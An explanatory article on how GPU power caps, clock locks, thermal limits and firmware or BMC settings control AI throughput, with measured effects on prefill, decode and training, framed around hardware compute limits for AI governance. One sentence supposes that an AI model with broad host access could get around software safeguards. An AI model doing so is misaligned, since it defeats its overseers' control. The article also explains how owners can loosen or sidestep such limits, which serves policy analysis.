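# Power caps, clock limits and BIOS modification as controls on GPU throughput

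## What determines how fast a GPU runs?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of arithmetic operations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and companies now use them for most AI computation, including both training and running models. A GPU's throughput is the amount of useful work it finishes per second. Throughput depends on the clock speeds of the chip's parts, how much power the board is allowed to draw, how hot the chip gets and what kind of work it has to do.

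Suppose, then, that someone wants a particular GPU to do less AI work per second. Which settings exist, and who controls them?

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, puts most of the settings that control its GPUs' speed in nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the driver (the software through which an operating system runs the GPU). NVIDIA's manual for the tool lists a power limit in watts, separate locks on the clock speeds of the arithmetic cores and the memory, and a target temperature. Rubin, a recent chip generation, adds an offset that can only lower the chip's clock speeds. Only the machine's administrator can change these settings. An ordinary user who tries gets a permission error, according to NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, a reference for programmers. The clock locks and power limits lapse when the machine reboots or the driver reloads.

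A power cap set by an administrator limits what other users of a shared computer can do. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Erlangen National High Performance Computing Center in Germany caps its H200s, a type of data-centre GPU, at 600 W instead of the default 700 W. Researchers who run jobs there without administrator rights cannot raise that cap. Someone who owns the machine is usually also its administrator and can change it.

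Most people who slow a GPU down want to save electricity or keep a building within its power budget, but a smaller group is interested in it as AI policy. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a hard legal limit on the rate of computation behind an AI system's outputs, as part of a plan to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. The limit would start at 10^20 FLOP/s (floating-point operations, such as one addition or multiplication, per second), which the essay roughly equates to about 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips running one system. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found two that would restrict the arithmetic rate or precision of the chips themselves. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) of Princeton make the engineering case, reasoning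 that an AI model with broad access to its host computer might get around safeguards written in software. On slower hardware, it would have to either take longer, which gives people time to investigate, or switch to a weaker model. The physics of chips makes "slower" harder to specify than all of these ideas assume.

### Clocks, voltage and watts

A GPU's speed depends mainly on its arithmetic cores and its memory. The cores, which NVIDIA groups into units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), multiply and add numbers. The memory, a set of separate chips next to the processor, holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the data being processed. Each part works in step with a clock, a signal that ticks a set number of times per second. The SM clock, which reaches 1,980 MHz on the H200, determines how many operations the cores can start each second. The memory clock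 determines bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second.

Voltage links a GPU's clock speed to its power draw. Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so a faster clock needs a higher voltage. The chip sets the voltage for each clock speed from a table called the voltage-frequency curve. Owners usually choose a frequency instead of setting the voltage directly. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that when they lower the frequency, the hardware lowers the voltage with it. This coupling is called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS).

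Every switch of a transistor charges or discharges a tiny capacitance, and the energy that takes grows with the square of the voltage. Multiply by the number of switches per second and the result is the chip's dynamic power:

P_dynamic ∝ C × V² × f

Here C is the total capacitance that switches in a typical clock cycle, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. If cutting the clock frequency by 20% also lowers the voltage by 10%, dynamic power falls to 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648 of its original value, a drop of about 35%. Work that depends only on the cores loses at most 20% of its throughput.

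The power saved by lowering the clock depends on how much the voltage falls with it. Where the voltage stays flat, a 20% clock cut saves only 20% of dynamic power. Where voltage falls in proportion to frequency, power varies with the cube of the clock, which is the approximation *GreenLLM* (2025) uses, and the same cut saves 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The last few hundred megahertz therefore use the most power for each unit of added speed, and a power cap removes them first. This makes power caps useful for saving energy but less effective for restricting computation, because a large cut in power may reduce computation only a little.

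The same formula explains why slower clocks save energy even though the job takes longer. If power is proportional to V² × f and the rate of work is proportional to f, then the dynamic energy per operation is proportional to V². In *Energy and Power Efficiency for Applications on the Latest NVIDIA Technology*, Gray (2024) of NVIDIA ran a molecular simulation on an H100 and lowered the SM clock from 1,980 to 1,200 MHz. The GPU's energy for the whole job fell from 197 to 134 kilojoules, although the run took longer. Across seven applications, including a language model, the best setting saved 20–30% of the GPU's energy. The rates at which power and run time changed with clock speed differed between applications.

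Some of a GPU's power draw does not depend on the SM clock. Transistors leak current even when they are not switching, and the board has fixed loads. The memory runs on its own clock, so it keeps drawing power when the owner slows the cores. At Erlangen, Ma and colleagues cut an H200's SM clock to a fifth while the GPU generated text, and power fell by only about a third.

Total power is thus a fixed floor plus a term that rises with throughput. *The Joule Point* (2026) reports a fit of this form, P = P₀ + a × θ^β, where θ is the throughput, P₀ the floor, a a constant and β an exponent of at least 1. The data came from 173 combinations of GPU, workload and measurement run, each measured at a range of power caps. The curve accounted for nearly all of the variation in the typical case (a median R² of 0.986, against 0.844 for a straight line). But each workload has its own curve, because power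 also depends on which circuits the work exercises. On the same GPU, two workloads with equal throughput differed by a factor of 2.7 in board power. A reading of 400 W is therefore not enough to tell how much work the chip is doing unless one also knows the workload.

### Waiting for arithmetic, waiting for data

A GPU's speed is often limited by its memory rather than its cores. A program has to fetch data from memory as well as compute on it, and since a GPU can do both at once, whichever takes longer determines the speed. Work is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if the fetching does.

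NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares two ratios to determine whether computation or memory bandwidth limits a program. A program's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. A processor's ops:byte ratio is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. The program is compute-bound if its arithmetic intensity is higher than the processor's ops:byte ratio and memory-bound if it is lower.

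The H200 can perform 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOPS) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, and its memory can deliver 4.8 trillion bytes per second (4.8 TB/s), a ratio of about 206 operations per byte. A program that does fewer than 206 operations on each byte it fetches leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 TFLOPS for BF16, but that rate applies only to specially prepared matrices whose zeros the chip can skip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the ordinary, "dense" rate as 989 TFLOPS.

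Language models fall on both sides of that threshold because they work in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every token. A prompt of 4,096 tokens requires about 4,000 operations per byte of weights. Including other data traffic lowers that ratio, but it stays well above 206, so prefill is compute-bound.

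Decode is the phase in which the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all the weights again for every token. For a model with 4 billion weights, the size that Ma and colleagues tested, at two bytes per weight, each token requires reading 8 billion bytes from memory, which takes about 1.7 milliseconds at 4.8 TB/s. The arithmetic is one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 8 billion operations in total. The cores could finish these in 8 microseconds at 989 TFLOPS, so they would be idle more than 99% of the time. Serving a batch of 32 requests together lets them share one pass over the weights, but that only raises the intensity to around 32 operations per byte, so decode is still memory-bound over a wide range of ordinary use.

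The two clocks therefore affect different workloads. Halving the SM clock halves peak arithmetic throughput and lowers the H200's break-even point from 206 to about 103 operations per byte. A compute-bound prefill slows down nearly in proportion. Decode for a single user performs about one useful operation per byte, far below either figure, so its speed hardly changes with the SM clock and depends mainly on the memory clock.

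Measurements on a single board at Erlangen show that a power limit can slow prefill without slowing decode. Under the centre's 600 W limit, with no other limit on the clocks, the large matrix multiplications of prefill ran at 1.5–1.6 GHz because they drove the cores hard enough to reach the limit. The corresponding operations in decode ran near 1.83 GHz.

The GPU in those experiments also had a third kind of waiting: it sat idle between one small program and the next while the host computer prepared the launch. In short generations at the default clock, it was busy less than half of the time. These gaps accounted for part of the slack that Ma and colleagues found in the SM clock. Serving software that closes them would leave less slack, so a slowdown measured with one software setup does not necessarily apply to another.

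"Two clocks" is itself a simplification. The cache (a small, fast memory on the chip) and the network that links it to the cores can have clocks of their own, and Ma and Forzani varied these separately in a simulated A100, an older data-centre GPU. They took one matrix multiplication to stand for each phase and cut one resource at a time to an eighth:

| Clock cut to one eighth | Prefill speed lost | Decode speed lost |
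|---|---|---|
| On-chip network | 87% | 59% |
| Cache | 70% | 30% |
| Main memory | 60% | 68% |

Decode lost the most from the cut to the memory clock, as the ratio predicts. Prefill is normally compute-bound, but it still lost 60%. Any deep enough cut moves the bottleneck, and cutting bandwidth to an eighth raises the break-even ratio eightfold, which is probably enough to make much of prefill memory-bound too. Ma and Forzani considered clocks too coarse for their purpose and preferred changes to the cache, some of which affected almost only one phase. With an eightfold cache delay, for example, decode lost 80% and prefill 3%. These cache changes are designs tested in a simulator, and no one can select them on a GPU today.

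### Where a limit can sit

The power formula is the same whoever chooses the numbers in it. How firmly a limit holds depends on where it is stored and who can rewrite it there. From the easiest to change to the hardest, the places are these:

1. A driver setting, such as a power limit or clock lock made with nvidia-smi. The administrator can change it in seconds, and a reboot erases it.
2. A table in the VBIOS, the firmware image stored on the graphics board. It holds the default power limit, the lowest and highest values the driver will accept, the voltage-frequency curve and the temperature limits. It survives a reboot, and changing it means writing a new image to the board, which people call flashing.
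3. Signed firmware. The chip checks the firmware for the maker's cryptographic signature and refuses to run an altered copy. An owner can still write whatever bytes they like to the board, but only the holder of the maker's secret key can produce a changed image that the chip will run.
4. A fuse, a one-time setting that the factory burns into the chip itself. No later software can restore it.

Each layer sets bounds for the one above it. nvidia-smi rejects any power limit outside the minimum and maximum that the board reports, so an administrator can move the limit only within a range that someone else chose. Signing mainly stops owners from editing the tables, so it is better understood as a lock on the second layer than as a separate store of limits. The signature check starts from the root of trust. This is unchangeable code or circuitry in the chip, and it checks the first piece of firmware.

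A power limit also depends on sensors outside all four layers. These measure the board's current and voltage, which the firmware uses to determine how many watts the board is drawing. If the sensors read low, genuine firmware with an untouched table will let the board draw more than its limit. A clock lock doesn't depend on these readings. Sensor errors can also go unnoticed in research. At Erlangen, the board's power readings agreed with its energy counter to within 2%, but both numbers came from the board, so their agreement could not reveal an inaccurate sensor.

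## How do power limits, clock locks and thermal limits work?

Firmware enforces a power limit by measuring the GPU's power draw and lowering the clock whenever the reading is too high, because no part of the GPU can hold the draw at a set wattage directly. A clock lock sets the frequency itself. A thermal limit lowers the clock when the chip gets too hot. All three slow the GPU, but restoring its speed may take a new power limit, a new frequency setting or better cooling, depending on which control is responsible.

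### The feedback loop behind a power limit

The power measurement starts at shunt resistors, tiny components with a very low, known resistance. Current from the power cables flows through them on its way to the chip. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) found shunts on NVIDIA boards from the Kepler generation of 2012 onward, except on some cheaper cards. One board taken apart for the study, an RTX 2060 Super, had 5-milliohm shunts. By Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor equals the current times the resistance, so a current of 12.5 amperes produces 62.5 millivolts across a 5-milliohm shunt. A monitoring chip reads this voltage, which gives the current and then the power. If the cable supplies 12 volts, 12.5 amperes delivers 150 watts. Boards without shunts estimate their power from how busy the chip's circuits are.

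A controller inside the GPU compares the measured power draw with the limit. If the draw is too high, the controller moves the chip down its voltage-frequency curve, to a slower clock and a lower voltage, and measures again, repeating this until the draw is within the limit. When the work gets lighter, the draw falls and the clock can rise again. *Characterizing the Impact of GPU Power Management on an Exascale System* (2025), a study run on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, describes this as a closed feedback loop.

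Suppose a board draws 350 W at 1,800 MHz and its administrator sets a limit of 300 W. If power varied with the cube of the clock, the firmware would have to lower the clock to about 1,710 MHz, which is 95% of its old value (the cube root of 300/350). A real board has fixed loads that do not shrink with the SM clock, so the firmware would have to go somewhat lower.

Yang and colleagues observed a power limit taking effect on an RTX 3090. They ran a test program on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of the card's SMs. Power rose by roughly equal amounts until the last step, which was smaller because the board had reached its 420 W limit. Administrators can use nvidia-smi to check whether a limit is slowing a GPU. It lists the reasons why the GPU's clocks are below the requested speed and how long each reason has applied, in microseconds.

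### The range a board will accept

The default, minimum and maximum power limits in the VBIOS differ from board to board. TechPowerUp's *Asus RTX 5090 32 GB BIOS* (2025) lists these values for a high-end gaming card, based on a BIOS image that a user uploaded and the site has not verified. The default target is 575 W and the limit is 600 W. The owner can adjust the target by −30% to +4%, or from about 402 W to 598 W, and most of that range is below the default.

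Data-centre boards may not allow a power limit above the default. The PCIe version of the H100 has a default and maximum of 350 W and a minimum of 200 W, according to NVIDIA's product brief (2022). The board uses two sensing pins in the power connector to detect how much power the cable can supply. With a cable in the 300 W class, the default and maximum both drop to 310 W. If the cable cannot supply the default, the card does not boot.

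For anyone who wants to slow a GPU down, the minimum power limit matters more than the maximum, because it determines how far the driver will let them cut power. The minimum is 70% of the default on the RTX 5090 and 57% on the H100 card. Ding, Antepara and colleagues report in *Maximizing Power-Constrained Supercomputing Throughput* that NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, offers its users caps on the older A100 from 400 W down to 100 W, a quarter of the default. A rule requiring every owner to cap their GPUs at 30% of default power would therefore be impossible to follow on some boards without new firmware.

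### How exact is the measurement?

A power cap can be no more accurate than the sensor it relies on. NVIDIA's documentation put the error of its power readings at ±5 W. Yang and colleagues checked the readings of roughly 20 GPUs against an external meter and found that the error grew with power. It was mostly within ±5%, which would be ±35 W on a 700 W board. The error differed between cards of the same model and could not be predicted from the model or manufacturer. Each card's readings were consistent, though. An RTX 3090's readings, plotted against the meter's, fell almost exactly on a straight line, but with the wrong slope. Some of the discrepancy may have come from the meter, whose rated current error of ±0.5 A is about 1.4% at the 3090's full load.

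If two boards have the same 400 W limit, but one's sensor reads 5% low and the other's reads 5% high, the first will settle at about 421 W and the second at about 381 W. Under the cube law, their clocks would differ by only about 3%. Sensor error therefore affects estimates of a data centre's power use more than estimates of its computation.

Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who checks a cap from outside the chip. Yang and colleagues found that on the A100 and H100, the most immediate reading nvidia-smi offers is a 25-millisecond average updated every 100 milliseconds, so it misses the power drawn in the other 75. The same short program on an A100 produced readings from 80 W to 200 W. The RTX 3090 can report an average over the full 100 milliseconds, which leaves no gap, but like most recent NVIDIA GPUs it reports an average over the past second by default. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes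 that researchers have had to make their GPU programs run several orders of magnitude longer to collect enough samples.

These are the readings that NVIDIA reports to users. The firmware's own control loop may well use faster readings, since a GPU can typically switch frequency within microseconds, but there is little public documentation of how the loop works. An inspector using nvidia-smi could confirm that a steady workload stays under its cap, but would probably miss a brief spike above it.

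An independent meter avoids relying on the board's own readings, but it also measures power used by other equipment. At NERSC, a node (one server in the cluster) has a nominal maximum of 2,340 W, of which its four A100s account for 1,600 W. Ding and colleagues compared the nodes' own power telemetry with meters on a whole cabinet and found the telemetry 11% lower on average. They attributed the difference to cooling equipment, such as pumps, that the telemetry leaves out. An inspector who read only the cabinet meter would have to subtract the power used by this equipment and by the nodes' other components to learn what the GPUs were drawing.

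### Clock locks

To lock the SM clock, an administrator gives a single frequency or a minimum and a maximum, and the GPU uses the closest settings it supports. Afzal, Kahler and colleagues (2025), in *GROMACS Unplugged*, list the settings on four NVIDIA data-centre GPUs:

| GPU | SM clock, in steps of 15 MHz | Memory clock |
|---|---|---|
| A40 | 210–1,740 MHz | 405 or 7,251 MHz |
| A100 | 210–1,410 MHz | 1,215 MHz only |
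| L4 | 210–2,040 MHz | 405 or 6,251 MHz |
| L40 | 210–2,490 MHz | 405 or 9,001 MHz |

The A100 has 81 SM clock settings and one memory clock setting. The other three GPUs have a second memory setting, 405 MHz, which is the memory's idle speed and between 1/22 and 1/15 of its normal clock. Afzal and colleagues left this setting out of their performance tests because the bandwidth was too low for realistic work.

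An administrator could not use the L40's memory clock to halve decode speed, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth, because the clock can only be set to full speed or a very low speed. On Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200 generation), a memory clock lock also doesn't take effect until the GPU next initialises, while an SM clock lock can take effect on a running machine.

A power cap slows a GPU only when the workload reaches the cap, while a clock lock applies all the time. The 600 W cap at Erlangen slowed prefill more than decode, because decode drew less power. Locking the SM clock at 1.5 GHz would have held both to the same clock speed.

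A clock lock sets a better-defined limit on computation than a power cap does. A chip's maximum arithmetic rate is the number of operations it can do per clock tick times the number of ticks per second, so for a given number format, an SM clock lock sets a definite ceiling. A power cap does not, because power also depends on the workload. Locks are not perfectly predictable either. The Oak Ridge study cites an earlier comparison, over more than 5,300 runs of a molecular simulation, in which frequency caps introduced variability that power caps did not. A lock also does not guarantee a minimum speed, because power and thermal limits can still push the clock below the requested frequency.

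### Why each clock speed needs its own voltage

At 1,980 MHz, a clock tick lasts about half a nanosecond. In that time, a signal must pass through a chain of transistors and settle so that the next stage of the circuit can read it. If the voltage is too low for the frequency, the transistors switch too slowly, some signals arrive late, and the circuit stores a wrong value. The program may then crash, or keep running and produce wrong answers.

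The voltage-frequency curve prevents this by pairing each frequency with a voltage at which the chip should run reliably. Chips from the same production line differ a little, so the maker has to leave a margin, and most chips could run on somewhat less voltage than the curve gives them. Owners who undervolt their GPUs use up this margin. The chip then draws less power at every clock speed, so firmware enforcing the same power limit will let it run faster.

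Undervolting therefore lets a GPU reach higher clocks under the same power cap. It doesn't raise the maximum frequency set by a clock lock. NVIDIA's offset for the Rubin generation also changes the voltage-frequency curve, but it pairs each voltage with a lower frequency than before.

### Thermal limits

Heat protection comes in stages. The firmware on an H100 card tracks the margin between the chip's temperature and its maximum operating temperature. When the margin reaches zero, software starts to lower the clocks. At 2°C past the maximum, hardware cuts the clocks by 50%, and at 5°C past it the GPU shuts down. The memory has its own temperature limit. On some boards the administrator can also set a target temperature, which the GPU tries to maintain under load. The RTX 5090 BIOS image in TechPowerUp's archive has a target of 90°C and a maximum of 105°C.

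A related circuit, the power brake, cuts the core clocks by half or more when it receives a signal from outside the GPU, for example from the server's power supply. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note on a server with H100s describes poor performance when this brake was active. The owner may see only a slow GPU until they find the reason in the log.

Could a regulator use temperature to cap throughput, by having the maker lower these thresholds? It would work badly, because the temperature of a chip depends on its cooling as well as on its power. In a steady state, roughly:

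T_chip = T_air + R × P

Here P is the power in watts and R is the cooler's thermal resistance, the number of degrees the chip warms per watt. The chip can therefore sustain at most (T_limit − T_air) / R watts.

Suppose the temperature limit is 87°C, the air entering the server is at 35°C and the cooler has a thermal resistance of 0.2°C per watt. The chip can sustain (87 − 35) / 0.2 = 260 W, and the firmware will slow it down if it draws more. If the owner installs stronger fans that reduce the resistance to 0.14°C per watt, the sustainable power rises to 371 W. That is above the H100 card's 350 W power limit, so temperature no longer restricts the chip. Keeping the old fans and chilling the air to 17°C would have nearly the same effect.

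The owner can make either change without a password or new firmware. The H100 card has a passive heat sink and no fan, so it relies on airflow from the server, which the owner chooses. The same thermal limit would also allow more computation in a cool machine room than in a hot one. The lower the threshold, the more the owner gains from better cooling, and some overclockers already use liquid nitrogen.

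### Who can change the settings on a data-centre machine?

People other than a server's administrator can also set its power limits. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping*, a guide for its eight-GPU servers, lists three sources of limits. The VBIOS defines the maximum, the administrator can set a limit through nvidia-smi, and another limit can be set through an out-of-band channel, which bypasses the server's operating system. The GPU applies whichever limit is lowest.

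The out-of-band limit usually comes from the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server's main board with its own network address and passwords. Data-centre operators use it to manage machines remotely, even when the operating system is down. In the guide's example, limiting the whole server to 6 kW lowers the limit on each GPU from 700 W to 562 W. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* documentation describes software that sets such limits across many machines at once, for processors, memory and individual GPUs.

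An administrator may not know that such a limit exists. In *Cannot set GraceHopper PowerCap over 700W*, a 2025 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described several machines with the GH200, a module that joins a GPU to a conventional processor. Some ran at up to 900 W, but others stopped at 700 W. On the 700 W machines, nvidia-smi listed 900 W as the maximum and reported success when the user requested it, but the limit stayed at 700 W. The user eventually found another limit in the BMC and didn't know who had set it. With the BMC's password, the user could raise it in one command.

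This arrangement would suit a company that rents out whole servers. The company could give a customer full administrator rights and still cap the GPUs through the BMC, as long as it kept the BMC password secret. The arrangement does not restrain an owner who runs the machine and has both the administrator and BMC passwords. The first real obstacle for that owner is the highest limit the VBIOS will accept, and how hard that is to bypass depends on whether the chip will run a modified VBIOS image.

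The settings also differ in how long they last. On Linux, driver settings can lapse even without a reboot, because the driver may unload when no program is using the GPU. An administrator can keep the driver loaded with persistence mode, but NVIDIA notes that this mode switches off at every reboot. The usual remedy is a script that sets the limit again at each startup, though anyone with administrator rights can delete it. *Set lower power limits (TDPs) for NVIDIA GPUs*, a guide from Lambda, which sold GPU workstations, describes this approach.

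A BMC keeps running while the server reboots, so a limit stored there need not lapse when the driver unloads. Another forum thread, *What is "Max Customer Boost Clocks" in nvidia-smi -q output*, describes an odd case in which a Tesla P4, an older data-centre card, had a clock ceiling that survived reboots. The owner reported that the manual did not explain how to remove it, and that an ordinary clock setting overrode it only until the next restart.

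Administrators can also give users some control. NERSC lets researchers choose a power cap for their own jobs through its job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines.

AMD GPUs have close equivalents of most of these controls. AMD's rocm-smi tool sets power and frequency caps, and a controller called the SMU changes the frequency and voltage. On Frontier's MI250X GPUs, the Oak Ridge researchers tested power caps from 140 W to the full 560 W and clock caps from 500 to 1,700 MHz. Much less is known about the accuracy of AMD's power sensors, so it is harder to judge how closely an AMD board keeps to its cap. According to *PowerSensor3*, only a few studies have used these sensors and reported their accuracy and sampling rate.

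## How much throughput do power and clock limits take away?

A power cap slows only the jobs whose power draw reaches it, so the loss of throughput varies widely. In tests from 2026, caps at 40–50% of a GPU's full power reduced throughput by anywhere from under 3% to about 68%. Clock locks also reduce throughput only slightly when the cores spend most of their time waiting for memory.

### Power caps on text generation

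Ma and colleagues tested power caps on decode with five language models of about 4 billion weights each. The tests used a single H200 under five caps, from 280 W to the default of 700 W. Batches ranged from 1 to 32 requests, and outputs from about 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

For one request with 1,000 output tokens, the cap made almost no difference. The GPU drew 150–215 W under every cap, its SM clock usually stayed near 1,830 MHz, and throughput varied by less than 2%. Results were similar for single requests with up to 32,000 output tokens and for batches of up to 32 requests with about 1,000 output tokens each. Across all of these cases, the GPU drew 147–292 W and throughput varied by less than 3%. These workloads hardly ever needed more than 280 W, so even a cap at that level, 40% of the default, had little effect.

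The power cap began to limit throughput when large batches were combined with long outputs. Most language models store data about every earlier token in a key-value cache and reread it for each new token. Each request in the batch has its own cache, which grows with the output. As the caches grew, the models that rely on them drew more power, approaching 700 W, and a 280 W cap cut their throughput by up to 44%. One model, which replaces most of the cache with a fixed-size summary, kept its speed under the same cap.

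An owner who serves short replies might therefore never notice a 280 W cap on an H200, while one who generates long documents for dozens of users at once could lose nearly half of their throughput. Which workloads a cap slows probably also depends on the serving software. Software that closes the idle gaps between small programs would raise the average power draw, so caps would slow more of the work.

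In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper threshold on a different GPU. They split a model with 27 billion weights across two RTX PRO 6000 cards, which can draw up to 600 W each, and gave it mathematics problems one at a time while lowering each card's power cap in steps of 100 W. Without a lowered cap, each card drew about 420 W. The model produced about 48 tokens per second under caps of 600, 500 and 400 W, but throughput fell by a factor of 3.1 at 300 W, to roughly 15 tokens per second.

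Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to lower clocks. It may be so steep because a power cap slows the cores but doesn't lower the memory clock, so the memory keeps using much of a shrinking budget. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) measured how power is divided between memory and the rest of the board on H100s and H200s. In a test that did little except move data, an H200's memory drew up to about 220 W. Under a 700 W cap, that leaves about 480 W for the rest of the board. If the memory drew as much under a 300 W cap, only about 80 W would be left.

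The H200 could not stay within a 200 W cap. The firmware lowered the SM clock to 345 MHz, the slowest speed the chip supports, but the board still drew about 250 W. The memory was still running at full speed, and the firmware had nothing left to slow. The H100, whose slower memory drew at most about 125 W, stayed within 200 W and kept its full bandwidth. A rule that set the same low cap for both chips would not slow this workload on the H100, and the H200 would be unable to comply.

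The 300 W cap reduced throughput much less when Luo and colleagues had the RTX PRO 6000 cards serve four requests per second. The whole server used 4% less energy per token than at 400 W, because its power fell by a larger percentage than its throughput. The cap could cut only about 200 W from the server's draw of around 1,330 W, so throughput fell by at most a little more than a tenth. It is unclear why the two workloads reacted so differently, since each card drew roughly 400 W in both.

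Whether a power cap slows a GPU also depends on how many requests it handles at once. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements of an H100 that drew about 300 W with one request in progress and about 600 W with 128. A 500 W cap would slow that GPU at 128 requests but not at one.

Throughput can differ greatly at nearly the same power draw. In the study by Luo and colleagues, two cards serving 16 requests per second produced 1,494 tokens per second and drew a total of 802 W. When they worked on one mathematics problem at a time, they produced 48 tokens per second and drew about 840 W. This 31-fold difference in throughput was far larger than the effect of any of the caps.

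### Clock locks on text generation

Ma and colleagues also locked the H200's SM clock at five speeds from 390 to 1,980 MHz, with the memory at its normal speed. Locking the clock at 780 MHz cuts the chip's peak arithmetic rate by 61%, but with 1,000 output tokens, decode throughput fell by about 1% or less, except for a 4% drop in one model at the largest batch size. The GPU also used 21–32% less energy per token. For single requests, three of the five models kept their speed even at 390 MHz.

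The fastest clock settings added almost no throughput. Going from 1,590 to 1,980 MHz raised power by about 9%, but the median change in throughput was below 0.1%. Long outputs in large batches again behaved differently. With 16,000 output tokens and batches of at least 16 requests, the two models with the most conventional design needed 1,590 MHz to keep their throughput loss within 5%.

The batches in that study stopped at 32 requests. In *POWERSLIDER*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested larger batches on an older A100, using a 34-billion-parameter model and clocks from 210 to 1,410 MHz. At batch sizes up to 128, throughput levelled off at around 810 MHz, or 57% of the top speed. At 256 and above, it rose almost in proportion to the clock up to 1,410 MHz.

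The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic explains most of this. The A100 needs about 156 operations per byte read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, and decode performs roughly one operation per byte for each request in the batch. A batch of 256 is therefore compute-bound, so every cut in the clock reduces throughput, while a batch of 64 leaves arithmetic capacity unused.

Even small batches slow down if the clock is low enough, because the cores also have to send requests to the memory. According to Li and colleagues, an A100 below about 810 MHz sends them too slowly to keep the memory busy. A clock lock therefore reduces throughput most for an owner who runs large batches, which is also how an owner gets the most tokens from the GPU. An owner who serves a few users at a time could lose almost no throughput at the same setting.

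A hobbyist's measurements show the same flattening on much smaller hardware. In *It makes no sense to me anymore to run my Sparks*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the owner of two DGX Sparks (desktop AI computers) described a sweep of 17 clock settings. Decode ran at 51.3 tokens per second with no lock (2,400 MHz), 47.7 at 1,400 MHz and 34.9 at 800 MHz. Locking the clock at 58% of its unlocked speed therefore reduced decode throughput by 7%, and locking it at a third reduced it by 32%. The owner also found that the machine used only certain clock steps, so a request for 1,200 MHz produced 1,098 MHz, which is 8.5% lower.

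### Prefill, training and dense matrix work

Prefill keeps the cores busy, so a clock lock affects it much more directly. Li and colleagues found that prefill throughput fell almost in proportion to the clock, so locking an A100 at 810 MHz would reduce it by about 43%. The owner of the two Sparks reported a smaller effect, with prefill losing 14% at 1,400 MHz, a 42% lower clock. This may be partly because the unlocked machines never sustained 2,400 MHz. Another user in the thread wrote that the standard cooling kept prefill from improving above about 2,100 MHz.

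Power caps most reliably limit large matrix multiplications, which make up most of prefill and training. Ujeniya and colleagues ran these multiplications on 16 H100s and 16 H200s, with 50 runs per GPU at each cap from 200 to 700 W. They used 64-bit numbers, which scientific computing needs and AI rarely does, so the exact percentages may differ for AI workloads. The multiplications drew as much power as each cap allowed. Between 500 and 700 W, each extra 100 W added only about 10% to throughput, so lowering the cap from 700 to 500 W, a 29% cut in power, reduced throughput by about 17%. Throughput fell much more steeply below 400 W.

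Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, describe why with a short formula. For matrix work that stays at the power cap, the running time is approximately

t ≈ E / P_cap

where E is the energy the job needs and P_cap is the cap. A job that needs 10,000 joules takes about 10 seconds at 1,000 W. Halving the cap would double the time if E stayed the same, but E falls too, because the voltage drops with the clock. That saving is largest near the top of the clock range and almost disappears at low clocks.

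At low clocks, the board's fixed power means that lowering the power cap cuts the clock by a larger proportion than the cap. Suppose that 100 W doesn't depend on the SM clock and the rest is proportional to it. A 300 W cap leaves 200 W for the clock-dependent part and a 200 W cap leaves 100 W, so cutting the cap by a third halves the clock. In *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026) measured four NVIDIA GPUs and found this linear relationship up to a certain frequency, above which power rose faster with the clock. A curve of this form typically matched the measured power to within 1%.

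The same study shows that whether a power cap limits a GPU depends heavily on the workload. A stress test designed to use as much power as possible reached the cap at every setting, while 5 of 11 molecular simulations stayed below the default limit on the newer GPUs.

Because a capped job's time depends on its energy, an owner can partly get around a watt cap by writing code that uses less energy. Liu and colleagues rewrote the matrix multiplication program for the B200, a 1,000 W data-centre GPU, so that it moved less data around the chip. NVIDIA's own program already ran those transfers at the same time as the arithmetic, so in the usual way of counting they added no time, but they still used energy. In one test the new program took 0.6% more clock cycles than NVIDIA's best but used 5.6% less energy, which let the firmware run the chip at a higher clock and finish 5.2% sooner. Across 60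 matrix shapes the average gain was 4.9% on the B200 and 6.6% on a version of the H100 with a 400 W limit.

That rewrite would have made the first test 0.6% slower under a clock lock low enough to keep the chip below its power limit. The 5% gain is small, but it shows that a watt cap restricts energy directly and arithmetic only indirectly. Nothing suggests that 5% is the most that better code could recover.

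Training results fit this pattern, although fewer come from data-centre GPUs. For *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) trained an image-recognition model on eight NVIDIA cards from five generations. They lowered each card's cap in steps of 20 W and measured the whole server's power with a physical meter. On the two newest generations, the best cap raised the number of images processed per joule by only 4–5%, so throughput fell by nearly the same percentage as the server's power. If the cap lowered the server's power by 20%, throughput would have fallen by about 16%. The study also cites an experiment on an H100 in which a cap improved efficiency by up to 45%, so the result for one card is a poor guide to another.

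Ujeniya and colleagues tested a similar image model on one H100 and one H200. The H200 was faster at high power caps because the model benefited from its extra memory bandwidth. The two were about equal at 400 W, and the H100 was faster below that. At 200 W the H200's cores dropped almost to their minimum clock and its performance fell sharply.

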